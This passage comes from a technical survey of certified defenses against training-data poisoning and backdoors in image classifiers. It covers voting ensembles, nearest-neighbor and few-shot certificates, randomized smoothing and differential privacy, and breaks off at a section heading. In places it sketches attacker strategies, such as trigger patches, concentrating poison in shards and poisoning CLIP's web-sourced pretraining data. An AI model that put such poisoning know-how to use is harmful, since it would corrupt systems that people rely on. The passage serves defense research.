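The benefit disappears once each shard contains enough poison for its model to learn the trigger. For the large square, 384 poisoned images, or about 24 per shard, were enough. The single-pixel trigger is harder to learn, and the ensemble resisted it even with 3,843 poisoned images, or about 240 per shard.

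This protection is unproven and depends on the learner and the attack. An attacker could design poison that teaches the trigger from one or two images, or try to concentrate the poison in a few shards if they knew the hash function. With 16 models that are each only about 11% accurate, the votes scatter over many classes, so a few corrupted models might be enough to decide the result.

Splitting the data should still help against attacks that need a fixed number of poisoned examples regardless of training set size, as in the language model experiments of Souly and colleagues.

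## Nearest-neighbor certificates

In a voting ensemble, each base model is trained on only part of the data, which lowers accuracy. Nearest-neighbor classifiers also use voting, but the votes come from the training examples, so there are no base models to train. The developer converts each training image into a list of numbers, called its features, and stores them with the image's label. To classify a new image, k-nearest-neighbor classification (kNN) finds the $k$ stored images with the closest features and returns their most common label. Radius-nearest-neighbor classification (rNN) instead counts the votes of all stored images within a fixed distance $r$.

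Both methods are decades old. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed that the methods' votes already provide a certificate.

### How many votes one poisoned example can change

Suppose class $a$ wins a kNN vote with $s_a$ votes and the runner-up $b$ has $s_b$. If the attacker inserts an example labeled $b$ close to the test input, $b$ gains a vote. The classifier still counts only $k$ neighbors, so the farthest one drops out, and if it had voted for $a$, the gap shrinks by two. Deleting a neighbor that voted for $a$ can do the same damage, because the next-closest example takes its place and may vote for $b$. Altering an example takes at most one neighbor out and puts one in. Every poisoned example therefore changes at most one neighbor, and the certified radius is

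$$e^* = \left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b + \mathbb{1}[a \text{ wins ties against } b]}{2} \right\rceil - 1.$$

For example, let $k = 15$, with ten votes for "dog", four for "cat" and one for "deer", and let "cat" win ties. The radius is 2 because two poisoned examples leave "dog" ahead by at least eight votes to six, while a third could produce a tie at seven, which "cat" wins.

Unlike DPA's certificate, this one can't be improved if the attacker can alter examples, because relabeling three of the ten "dog" neighbors as "cat" would change the prediction.

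An altered example counts as one change here, as in bagging, whereas DPA counts it as two. The number of voters can also be much larger than in DPA. With $k = 5{,}000$ on CIFAR-10, altering up to about 2,500 images cannot overturn a unanimous vote. DPA would need 10,000 shards of five images each to reach the same maximum.

The proof requires a fixed rule for choosing between training examples at the same distance from the test input. Most kNN programs choose at random, so the neighbors could change even without poisoning. Jia and colleagues suggest ranking the examples by a cryptographic hash of their contents, so that poisoning cannot change the order of the clean ones.

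The certificate also covers the "poison frogs" attack. One poison image was enough for the attack to succeed against a model with a retrained last layer, but in a kNN classifier that image casts at most one of the $k$ votes.

In rNN, an inserted example doesn't displace an existing neighbor. It adds at most one vote for the rival, and a deletion removes at most one vote from the winner. Only an altered example can do both, so the formula above also holds for rNN but underestimates its robustness if the attacker can only insert. With ten votes against four, rNN would withstand five inserted examples instead of two. However, an unusual input may have few or no neighbors within the radius, which leaves it with little or no protection.

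### Certifying several test inputs together

Because rNN neighbors don't displace each other, Jia and colleagues could also bound how many predictions one poisoned dataset can change. Their method works on groups of test inputs in which each input has a different predicted label.

Suppose rNN classifies one image as "dog" with a lead of 150 votes and another as "ship" with a lead of 160, and the attacker may alter 100 training examples. Each altered example can shrink a lead by two votes, so neither prediction can be certified on its own. However, at least one of the two must survive. Even if all 100 altered examples become votes for rival classes near both images, the attacker must also remove at least 50 "dog" votes to overturn the first prediction and at least 60 "ship" votes to overturn the second. Each training example has only one label, so the attacker would have to alter at least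 110 different examples to overturn both.

The proof favors the attacker by assuming that the same 100 new examples can vote against both images. The proof doesn't work for kNN, because one inserted example can replace a "dog" neighbor of one image and a "ship" neighbor of another.

A group can contain at most one input per class, so the choice of groups matters. For a budget of $e$, grouping can only help inputs whose vote lead is between about $e$ and $2e$. With a larger lead, the input already has its own certificate, and with a smaller one, the attacker can change the prediction without removing any votes. Jia and colleagues excluded both kinds and grouped the rest, starting with the largest lead in each class. This certified more predictions than random grouping.

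### Results on digits and photographs

In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues computed image features with the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a 2005 formula that describes an image by the directions of its edges. They measured distance as the sum of the absolute differences between features and set $k$ to 5,000 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The comparison used settings that gave the methods similar clean accuracy. DPA used 2,500 shards on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10, and bagging used 20 and 300 images per model. kNN and rNN had higher certified accuracy than both ensembles on both datasets. With 1,000 poisoned MNIST images, rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than DPA's.

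At this budget, certified accuracy is about 41% for rNN and about 18% for bagging. It is zero for DPA with 2,500 shards, which cannot certify predictions against more than 625 altered images. Joint certification, which certifies inputs in groups, accounts for 15.1 percentage points of rNN's certified accuracy, or about two thirds of its lead over bagging. The bagging and DPA results did not use joint certification.

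The results were similar for backdoors whose trigger was a white square in the corner of each test image. The square did not change a clean classifier's predictions, so the votes were about as lopsided as before.

Clean accuracy was probably about 94% on MNIST but only about 50% on CIFAR-10, judging by Levine and Feizi's results for DPA with similar numbers of shards. A smaller $k$ or $r$ raises clean accuracy, but certified accuracy falls faster as the budget grows.

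Better features help more than adjusting $k$. Jia and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with features from CLIP, an OpenAI network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Against 500 poisoned images, kNN's certified accuracy rose 43.0 percentage points.

### The features must come from clean data

The proof assumes that poisoning leaves the distances between the test input and the untouched training examples unchanged. This is true for HOG features because their formula uses no training data. If the developer trains a feature extractor on the collected images, a single poisoned image can shift the features of every other image and reorder the neighbors of every test input. The number of changed votes then has no useful bound, so the certificate no longer holds. Even rescaling the features by their average over the training set would break the proof.

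SS-DPA avoids this problem only because its attacker cannot change the images. If an attacker can insert or alter images, the feature extractor has to come from a source other than the poisoned training set.

For this reason Jia and colleagues avoided pretrained extractors in their main comparison, although the earlier bagging experiments had used one. They report the CLIP result on the assumption that CLIP is clean. But CLIP's training pairs come from the internet, so an attacker who can post images online may be able to poison them. Poisoned pretraining data doesn't count toward the budget of 500, which covers only the 50,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images.

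A developer can still compute a radius with a poisoned extractor, and it may be large. If the attacker has made the extractor place a target image in the middle of the wrong class, nearly all of the image's neighbors vote for that class. The certificate then guarantees that changing a few hundred labeled images would not alter the wrong prediction.

### The same features inside an ensemble

If nearest neighbors tolerate far more poison than DPA, that is a problem for the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which implies that DPA is near optimal with the right base learner. Wang and colleagues replied that Jia and colleagues had given the two methods different learners. HOG features contain useful knowledge about images that a network trained from scratch on a small shard has to learn from the data.

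They tested this by using rNN on HOG features as the base learner for DPA. Each base model takes a vote among the images in its own shard that lie within the radius, and abstains if there are none. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy curves were similar to those of kNN and rNN. They note that the original advantage over DPA appeared when the required clean accuracy was low.

The similarity is not surprising, because with one image per shard, each base model would vote for its image's label when that image was close enough and abstain otherwise, which is exactly rNN. The experiment removes an apparent counterexample to the conjecture without proving it, and suggests that most of the gain came from the features.

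Nearest neighbors need no training, and their certificates are exact, unlike those for bagging. But the developer has to keep the whole training set and search it for every prediction. Nearest neighbors also rely entirely on the features they are given, while an ensemble of networks can learn its own features and still have a certificate.

### Certificates for a handful of labeled examples

With good pretrained features, a developer can build a classifier from a few labeled examples per class, which is called few-shot classification. Voting is a crude way to use so few examples because it ignores how close each one is to the test input. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) uses the distances themselves.

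Suppose there are $K$ labeled examples in each class. For each class, FCert sorts the distances from the test input to these examples, drops the $K'$ smallest and the $K'$ largest, and averages the rest. It predicts the class with the smallest average. If the attacker alters $T \le K'$ examples of a class with sorted distances $d_1 \le \dots \le d_K$, the average $R$ stays within

$$\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1-T}^{K-K'-T} d_i \;\le\; R \;\le\; \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i.$$

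The prediction is safe if the upper bound for the winner is below the lower bound for every other class.

Suppose $K' = 1$, with five dogs at distances 1 to 5 from the test image and five cats at distances 6 to 10. The middle three distances average 3 for "dog" and 8 for "cat". An attacker can raise the "dog" average the most by replacing the nearest dog with an image at least as far away as the farthest dog, which brings the average to 4. Replacing the farthest cat with a very close image lowers the "cat" average to 7. The prediction is still "dog", even with one altered image in each class.

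The certificate is tight because an attacker who alters one more example than the radius allows can force a different prediction or a tie, using only copies of existing images. This tightness result applies to the classifier the developer runs, unlike the one for bagging.

FCert cannot certify against altering half the examples of a class, because $K'$ must be smaller than $K/2$. Wang, Zou and Jia tested it on three image datasets with features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network from Meta. Without poisoning, FCert was about as accurate as undefended few-shot methods, and its certified accuracy was higher than their accuracy under an actual attack. They also attacked FCert itself, with $K'$ set to 5, on a task with 15 bird species and 15 photographs of each. Its accuracy was 98.0% without poisoning and 94.0% with four altered photographs per species, but fell to 53.6% with six and to zero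 with eight.

The conference reviewers of *FCert* doubted that poisoning such small datasets was a realistic threat in general. A developer who needs only 25 images could take them from a trusted source. If they come from the web, though, inspecting them may not reveal attacks like "poison frogs".

Wang, Zou and Jia assume that a trusted company has trained the feature extractor. They acknowledge that attackers can poison pretraining data, but argue that known targeted attacks change the features of only a few inputs, while certified accuracy is measured over many. This argument is reasonable for average accuracy, but it doesn't help a person whose input the attacker has targeted.

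### Adding the names of the classes

CLIP places images and text in the same feature space, so a classifier can also compare a photograph with the phrase "a photo of a dog". LeFCert, the method in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, adds this comparison to FCert. The score for each class includes the distance from the test image to the class name, weighted by how far the labeled examples lie from that name. LeFCert trims both sets of distances, so the certificate works as it does in FCert. The comparison with the other methods used CLIP features, five classes and ten examples per class.

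| Method | CIFAR-FS, clean | CIFAR-FS, 3 altered | tieredImageNet, clean | tieredImageNet, 3 altered | CUB200 birds, clean | CUB200 birds, 3 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 80% | 48% | 82% | 56% | 86% | 46% |
| DPA | 88% | 60% | 88% | 66% | 94% | 66% |
| FCert | 88% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 96% | 66% |
| LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 98% | 92% | 96% | 84% |

Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so one image changes a figure by two percentage points and small differences mean little. LeFCert's lead over FCert is too large to dismiss, and it was larger still in a test on 500 CIFAR-FS images, where certified accuracy against four altered examples was 90% for LeFCert and 37% for FCert. A collective certificate raised LeFCert's figure to 94%. DPA, whose base models here average the features of a few examples, did better than kNN on every dataset, so the advantage that Jia and colleagues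 found for nearest neighbors does not hold in this setting.

Much of LeFCert's gain comes from relying more on CLIP. The attacker can alter the labeled examples but not the class names, so a classifier that used only the names would be immune to this kind of poisoning. The comparison does not include this natural baseline. Giving the names more weight also makes the guarantee depend more on CLIP being clean.

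With five altered examples, half of one class, all four methods certify nothing. A variant of LeFCert can certify predictions against more altered examples by assuming that the attacker changes each image only slightly, by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1. It makes 1,000 noisy copies of each image, removes most of the noise with an image-generating model, and averages the copies' features, which limits how far a small change to the image can move the average. On tieredImageNet it certified 48% of test images against seven altered examples, with a clean accuracy of 96%. Classifying 50 test images took 3,678 seconds, compared with 5.5 for the basic version.

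## Certificates from random noise on labels and inputs

Voting ensembles and nearest neighbors limit how many votes each poisoned example can affect, while randomized smoothing relies on noise. The developer perturbs the training data at random, trains a model on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The final prediction is the models' most common answer. If the attacker has made only small changes, a perturbed copy of the poisoned data could almost as easily have come from the clean data, so the vote shares for clean and poisoned data can't differ much.

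Because the noise is added to the training data rather than to a test image, each vote needs its own training run unless there is a shortcut. Bagging is the special case where the only randomness is which examples each model trains on.

Despite its similar name, label smoothing is a different technique, a common regularizer that trains a single model on softened labels, such as 90% "dog" with the remaining 10% spread over the other classes. It involves no vote and gives no certificate.

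### Flipping labels at random

Rosenfeld and colleagues used random label flips to certify against adversarial flips. In a two-class task, each training label flips independently with probability $q$, and the prediction is the answer that a classifier trained on the noisy labels is most likely to give. Let $p$ be the probability of that answer.

Suppose the attacker flips $r$ labels. The proof compares the noisy labels with and without the attack using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily samples reveal which of two distributions produced them. Here it equals $r(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, so every adversarial flip adds the same amount. The majority answer can't change while the divergence is at most $-\frac{1}{2}\ln(4p(1-p))$, which gives the certificate

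$$r \;\le\; \frac{-\ln\left(4p(1-p)\right)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

With $q = 0.4$, each adversarial flip adds 0.081 to the divergence. If the winner has 99% of the vote, the limit on the divergence is 1.61, so the certified radius is 19 flips. With the same vote share, the radius would be 322 flips at $q = 0.475$ and zero at $q = 0.1$. More noise makes the attacker's flips harder to distinguish from random ones, but it also makes the labels less informative, which usually lowers the winner's vote share $p$.

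At low noise, a useful radius requires a nearly unanimous vote. Certifying 100 flips at $q = 0.1$ requires the losing answer to have a probability below $10^{-153}$, and no developer could train enough models to establish that by sampling. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier, fitted by least squares to fixed features. Its score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$, where $y_i$ is 0 or 1 and the weights $\alpha_i$ depend only on the features. The classifier answers 1 if the score is at least 1/2. Since the flips are independent, the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent random terms, limits the probability that the noisy score falls on the other side:

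$$\Pr\left[\text{score} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\right] \le \min_{t>0}\; e^{t/2} \prod_{i:\,y_i=1}\left(q + (1-q)e^{-t\alpha_i}\right)\prod_{i:\,y_i=0}\left(1-q+qe^{-t\alpha_i}\right).$$

A computer can find the best $t$ quickly. With thousands of labels and small weights, the random flips mostly cancel out, so this probability can be extremely small. The developer plugs the resulting lower bound on $p$ into the certificate. No step involves sampling, so the guarantee has no failure probability. On most of the datasets, certifying a prediction took about as long as running an ordinary neural network.

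The certificate is somewhat loose. An exact combinatorial calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same $p$, but the developer has to compute a large table beforehand.

The table shows certified accuracy for one noise level on each dataset. When a dataset has more than two classes, a flipped label changes to one of the other classes at random.

| Dataset | Training examples | $q$ | 1 flip | 10 flips | 100 flips |
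|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ones and sevens | 13,007 | 0.3 | 93.99% | 93.20% | 89.18% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 60,000 | 0.0125 | 56.93% | 56.89% | 52.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.012 | 71.80% | 71.58% | 62.34% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.0001 | 89.50% | 86.67% | 51.67% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 0.1 | 75.85% | 70.34% | 47.88% |

On Dogfish, 23 label flips could overturn nearly every prediction of an undefended network, but this classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against that many flips. On the ones and sevens, its clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. When a simple attack flipped 100 labels, the undefended network was still right on 91.6% of the test images, which is more than the defense could certify. With 500 flips, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 46.7%, while the defense's certified accuracy was 74.7%.

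The ones and sevens tolerate a lot of noise. With $q = 0.475$, which makes the labels close to coin flips, certified accuracy against 2,000 adversarial flips was still 63.8%. On harder tasks, large $q$ brought the vote close to chance, so less noise worked better. Regularization also helped, as an unregularized classifier on the ones and sevens had nearly 100% clean accuracy but much smaller certified radii.

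The features must be learned without any labels the attacker could have changed. For the ones and sevens, Rosenfeld and colleagues learned them from the other eight digits, and for CIFAR-10 they used self-supervised learning on the unlabeled images. For the full MNIST dataset they used only 30 simple statistical components, which helps explain the 57%. SS-DPA, which also relies on features learned without labels, later achieved larger label-flip radii, but it has to train an ensemble.

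### Noise on the training inputs

To defend against backdoors, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of every training input. Let $\delta_i$ be the attacker's change to input $i$, $p_A$ a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Let $\Phi$ be the standard normal distribution function, and let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the values at which it equals $p_A$ and $p_B$. The prediction stays the same if

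$$\Delta \;<\; \sigma\,\frac{z_A - z_B}{2}, \qquad \text{where } \Delta^2 = \sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the total Euclidean distance between the clean and poisoned inputs.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the limit is 0.64, on a scale where changing one pixel from black to white counts as 1. If the attacker adds the same trigger of size 0.1 to $r$ images, the total change is $0.1\sqrt{r}$, so the certificate covers up to 41 images. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models gives a limit of only about 1.2 at 99.9% confidence, which covers changing one pixel from black to white in one image, but not one pixel in each of two images.

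A neural network's output isn't a simple function of its training inputs, so the least-squares shortcut has no counterpart. The developer has to draw many noisy training sets, train a network on each, and estimate the vote shares from the networks' predictions. Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To limit the computation, they started from pretrained networks and fine-tuned them on 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images, or 1% for ImageNette. The certificate doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data.

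Networks trained on noisy images do poorly on clean ones, so Weber and colleagues also add noise to the test image before each network classifies it. The noise for a given network has to be the same every time, so they generate it from a hash of the trained model file. On ImageNette, adding this noise raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

RAB lowered accuracy on clean test images slightly. With a one-pixel trigger of size 0.1 in the training data, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.6% on MNIST, from 59.9% to 56.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.0% to 91.6% on ImageNette. Weber and colleagues also tested RAB on only the triggered images that had fooled an undefended network. It classified 41.2% of these correctly on MNIST and certified 23.5%. The corresponding figures were 42.9% and 24.5% on CIFAR-10, and 38.6% and 15.9% on ImageNette.

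For nearest-neighbor classifiers, Weber and colleagues derived an exact algorithm for the smoothed vote that needs no sampling and takes polynomial time for a fixed number of neighbors and classes. With three neighbors, it took about 2.5 seconds per test input. On a dataset of 4,601 emails, clean accuracy was 98.4% and certified accuracy on the successful one-feature triggers was 36.4%. On raw MNIST pixels, certified accuracy was only 0.8%.

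The RAB certificate compares two models on the same triggered test image. One is trained on triggered images and the other on the same images without the trigger, with identical labels. If the attacker also relabeled the images, as in the stop sign attack, the certificate does not cover the effect of the false labels. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the system vulnerable to label flips.

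### Why large inputs are harder

Gaussian noise certifies a total distance, so small changes to many pixels add up. If the attacker changes every pixel by 1% of its range, the distance for an image with $d$ values is $0.01\sqrt{d}$. That is 0.28 for an MNIST digit (784 values), 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph (3,072 values) and 3.9 for a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The limit of 0.64 from the earlier example covers five MNIST digits or one CIFAR-10 photograph, but not even one of the larger photographs. A larger $\sigma$ would raise the limit, but too much noise makes the images impossible to classify.

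The number of poisoned images works the same way, because the models train on all of them. A total of 0.64 spread evenly over 60,000 images allows each image to move by only 0.0026.

Discrete noise has a similar problem. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reported that existing smoothing methods with additive noise had limited effectiveness against backdoors. In *BagFlip*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) compared their defense with the 2020 paper's method, which had been tested on only 100 training images of ones and sevens. The earlier method certified 36% of test images with no poisoned training data and none at a poisoning budget of 0.5%. Its lookup table for certificates on the full MNIST dataset would have needed about 8,000 terabytes of memory.

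### Combining random samples with random flips

BagFlip shrinks the problem by adding noise only to small random samples of the training data. Each base model draws $k$ training examples with replacement, as in bagging, and then randomizes their input values. Each value stays the same with probability $\rho$ and otherwise becomes one of the other possible values. BagFlip can also randomize the labels this way and, for backdoors, does the same to the test input.

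Bagging has to count every sample that contains a poisoned example as lost. Noise can save part of these samples if the attacker made only small changes. Suppose the images are black and white, the noise keeps each pixel's color with probability $\rho = 0.8$, and the attacker flipped one pixel of an image. After the noise, that pixel has its original color 20% of the time, compared with 80% in a noisy copy of the clean image. The two distributions overlap by 40%, so the poisoned sample is only partly lost. With eight flipped pixels, the overlap falls to 7%, and the noise is almost useless.

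To compute the radius, Zhang and colleagues apply the same Neyman-Pearson argument as for bagging. There are too many possible noisy samples to go through one by one, so they group samples that contain the same number of poisoned examples and whose values after the noise are closer to the clean version than to the poisoned one, or the reverse, by the same amount. All samples in a group then have the same ratio between their probabilities under the clean and the poisoned data, which reduces the calculation to about $k^2d$ groups. They also ignore samples with many poisoned examples, which are very unlikely, and correct the bound for the omission. For MNIST, this omission reduced the preparation time from 85 hours to 2, compared with 16 seconds for bagging.

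The next table compares the two methods on MNIST, with 1,000 models and 100 images per model. The attacker alters training images but not test images.

| Method | Clean accuracy | 300 images, one pixel each | 600 images, one pixel each | 1,200 images, one pixel each | 240 images, any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 94.54% | 66.84% | 0% | 0% | 77.61% |
| BagFlip, $\rho = 0.9$ | 93.62% | 75.95% | 27.73% | 0% | 74.19% |
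| BagFlip, $\rho = 0.8$ | 90.72% | 73.94% | 46.20% | 24.23% | 60.56% |

BagFlip clearly helps against one-pixel changes, but with $\rho = 0.8$, bagging was already better when the attacker could change eight pixels per image. If the attacker can replace whole images, the noise only makes the models less accurate.

Backdoors are harder to certify against because every model receives the altered test input, however few of them train on poisoned images. In the black-and-white example with two classes, if the attacker changes one pixel of the test image, the winning class needs more than 87.5% of the vote even with no poisoned training images. But the certificate is stronger than RAB's. It guarantees that the poisoned ensemble gives the triggered image the same label that the clean ensemble gives the image without the trigger, so it also covers triggers that would change a clean model's prediction.

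Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with RAB's published results on zeros and ones from MNIST, with one changed pixel per image. At a budget of 1.5% of the training set, BagFlip with $\rho = 0.7$ had a certified accuracy of 95.8%, while RAB's was zero. On two classes of CIFAR-10, BagFlip had a certified accuracy of 29.2% at a budget of 0.2%, with a clean accuracy of 71.7%. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, and on EMBER, a large malware dataset, BagFlip's certified radius against backdoors was almost zero.

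Training 1,000 MNIST models took about 16 hours on one GPU, roughly the same as for bagging. However, the failure probability applies to a fixed number of predictions. Once the developer has made that many, they have to retrain the ensemble to keep the same guarantee.

### One calculation for many kinds of noise

Each of these certificates needed its own proof, and changing the type of noise or what the attacker may do required a new one. Rose and Oprea developed a framework that handles many combinations of noise and attack with one calculation. Their attacker can alter up to $m$ training examples, each within a chosen distance, and can also change labels and the test input. Their defense draws random samples, adds noise to the inputs and, if needed, to the labels, and takes a vote.

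The calculation uses $f$-divergences, a family of measures of how different two distributions are. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, the divergence of $\nu'$ from $\nu$ is the average under $\nu$ of $f$ applied to the ratio of their probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence and the total variation distance are both members of this family. Suppose the developer knows that no allowed attack can move the noisy training data further than $\tau_i$ in the divergence $D_{f_i}$. Let $\theta$ contain the vote shares of the winner, the runner-up and all other classes, and let $\zeta$ contain the three shares after an attack. No allowed attack can produce shares that violate

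$$D_{f_i}(\zeta\,\|\,\theta) \le \tau_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The developer therefore finds the smallest lead the winner can have over the runner-up among all shares that meet these conditions. If that lead is positive, the winner stays ahead. This problem has only three unknowns, however large the dataset is.

What remains is to find the $\tau_i$, and here the sampling and the noise can be treated separately. With Gaussian noise, samples of $k$ examples, and changes of at most $\varepsilon$ per example in Euclidean distance, the total variation distance is at most

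$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \binom{k}{s}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{s}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k-s}\left[2\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right].$$

Here $s$ is the number of poisoned examples in a sample. The first part is the probability of drawing $s$ of them, and the bracket is how much of such a sample the developer must count as lost. In plain bagging, the bracket is 1 whenever $s \geq 1$.

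In the earlier bagging example, with 60,000 training examples, 100 per model and a vote gap of 0.8, the certified radius was 305. If the attacker can move each image by at most 1 and the developer adds noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, a sample with one poisoned image counts as only 68% lost, and the radius for the same vote gap rises to about 460. If the attacker can move each image by 2, the sample is 95% lost and the benefit nearly disappears. In Rose and Oprea's MNIST experiments, the certificate for changes of size 2 also nearly matched that of plain bagging.

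Total variation is the simplest choice, but it doesn't always give the tightest certificates. Hockey-stick divergences, a related group, give the best ones. With them, the framework gives the same radii as BagFlip in every setting that Zhang and colleagues considered. It also computes these radii faster when the attacker can change only a few values per input, because the running time depends on the number of changed values, not the input size.

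On the ones and sevens, the method had a certified accuracy above 45% against clean-label backdoors with 2% of the training set poisoned, while RAB certified nothing beyond 0.5%. The attacker could move each poisoned image and the test image by a distance of 1. The method does better because of its sampling. If 600 of 60,000 images are poisoned, a sample of 100 contains one of them on average, while RAB's noise has to mask all 600 changes at once.

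Without poisoning, plain bagging always had higher accuracy than bagging with noise. Label noise improved on plain bagging only for two-class tasks, probably because the label is the model's only signal of what to learn, while an image can lose many pixels and still be recognizable. The framework also uses no information about how the particular learner behaves. Rose and Oprea say they don't understand well how to divide the randomness between sampling and noise.

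### Which attacks the noise covers

| Method | Label flips | Altered inputs | Inserted or deleted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise with a linear classifier | Yes | No | No |
| RAB | No | Yes, if the total change is small | No |
| BagFlip | Yes | Yes, best for changes to a few values | No |
| Rose and Oprea's framework | Yes | Yes, best for small changes | No |
| Plain bagging | Yes | Yes, any change | Yes |

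Noise alone can't certify against inserted examples. A certificate requires the noisy versions of the clean and poisoned data to overlap, meaning that some noisy dataset could have come from either. Weber and colleagues prove that their condition for a certificate can never hold without this overlap. If the attacker inserts one example into a set of 50,000, every noisy copy of the poisoned set has 50,001 examples and every noisy copy of the clean set has 50,000, so they can't overlap however much noise the developer adds to the labels or pixels.

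Drawing random samples of a fixed size removes this problem, so plain bagging can cover insertions. BagFlip and Rose and Oprea's method also draw such samples, but their theorems cover only attackers who alter existing examples. None of the four noise-based certificates covers an attacker who posts new pages for a web crawler to collect. A developer worried about this attacker needs bagging, DPA or nearest neighbors.

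Limits on the size of each change are also hard to justify in practice. An attacker who can edit an image file can usually replace the whole image, and a Post-it note on a stop sign changes far more than a few pixels. Restricting the attacker to label flips is easier to justify, because an annotator who assigns labels may have no way to change the inputs.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove their label certificate only for fixed features, so the proof doesn't cover clean-label attacks like "poison frogs", which alter images. They suggest that the certificate still applies, arguing that moving an image's features away from its label is equivalent to changing the label. But an altered image changes the weights $\alpha_i$ of the other training labels as well as its own, and the number of certified flips doesn't limit that effect.

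## Differential privacy and gradient clipping

The smoothing methods so far add noise to the training data, but a developer can instead add noise during training, each time the model's weights change. The proof of robustness then comes from differential privacy (DP), which researchers first developed to protect people whose records appear in a dataset. DP limits how much any one record can change the model, so nobody can learn much about one person from the model, and one poisoned example can't change it much. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) used this limit to bound what a poisoning attacker can achieve.

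### What differential privacy limits

A randomized training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Under $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, adding one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. The probabilities are over the random noise in training. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, the factor is 1.65. If a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of reading a certain stop sign as a speed-limit sign, one poisoned example can raise that chance to at most 1.65%, whatever the example contains. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise and usually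 lowers accuracy.

The same argument extends to larger attacks. If the attacker changes $k$ examples, the developer can imagine making the changes one at a time and apply the definition at each step. An outcome with probability $p$ on clean data then has a probability of at most

$$e^{k\varepsilon}\,p + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

on the poisoned data. This is called group privacy. Because the factor grows exponentially, the bound soon becomes useless. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, five poisoned examples could raise the 1% chance to 12%, and nine could raise it to 90%. With ten, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out.

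### Training with DP-SGD

DP-SGD is the most widely used way to train neural networks with differential privacy. It changes ordinary stochastic gradient descent in three places, and each step goes as follows:

1. Include each training example in the batch independently with probability $\gamma$.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for every example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
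3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$. A longer gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to length $C$, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and use the result to update the weights.

With learning rate $\eta$ and expected batch size $B$, the update is

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \frac{\eta}{B}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)\right].$$

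In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 models with a clipping norm of $C = 1$, noise of $\sigma = 3$ and batches of about 128 of the 50,000 images. Eight passes over the data take 3,125 steps, and each image is used in about eight of them. In each of those steps, an attacker who controls the image can choose the direction in which it moves the sum of the gradients, but clipping limits the distance to 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 in every direction.

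The developer must also track $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ over the whole run, because each step reveals a little more about the data. Adding up the $\varepsilon$ of every step gives a valid upper bound, but one that is far too high, since the noise in different steps partly cancels out. A program called a privacy accountant calculates a tighter bound from the sampling rate, the noise and the number of steps. The clipping norm $C$ doesn't enter this calculation, because the noise scales with it.

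Some common network components break the guarantee. Batch normalization rescales each image's features using averages over the whole batch, so a poisoned image also changes the gradients of the clean images, and clipping the poisoned image's gradient doesn't limit that effect. Saxena and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet and keeping its normalization constants fixed. Their certificates therefore assume that the pretraining data is clean.

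### A floor under the attacker's cost

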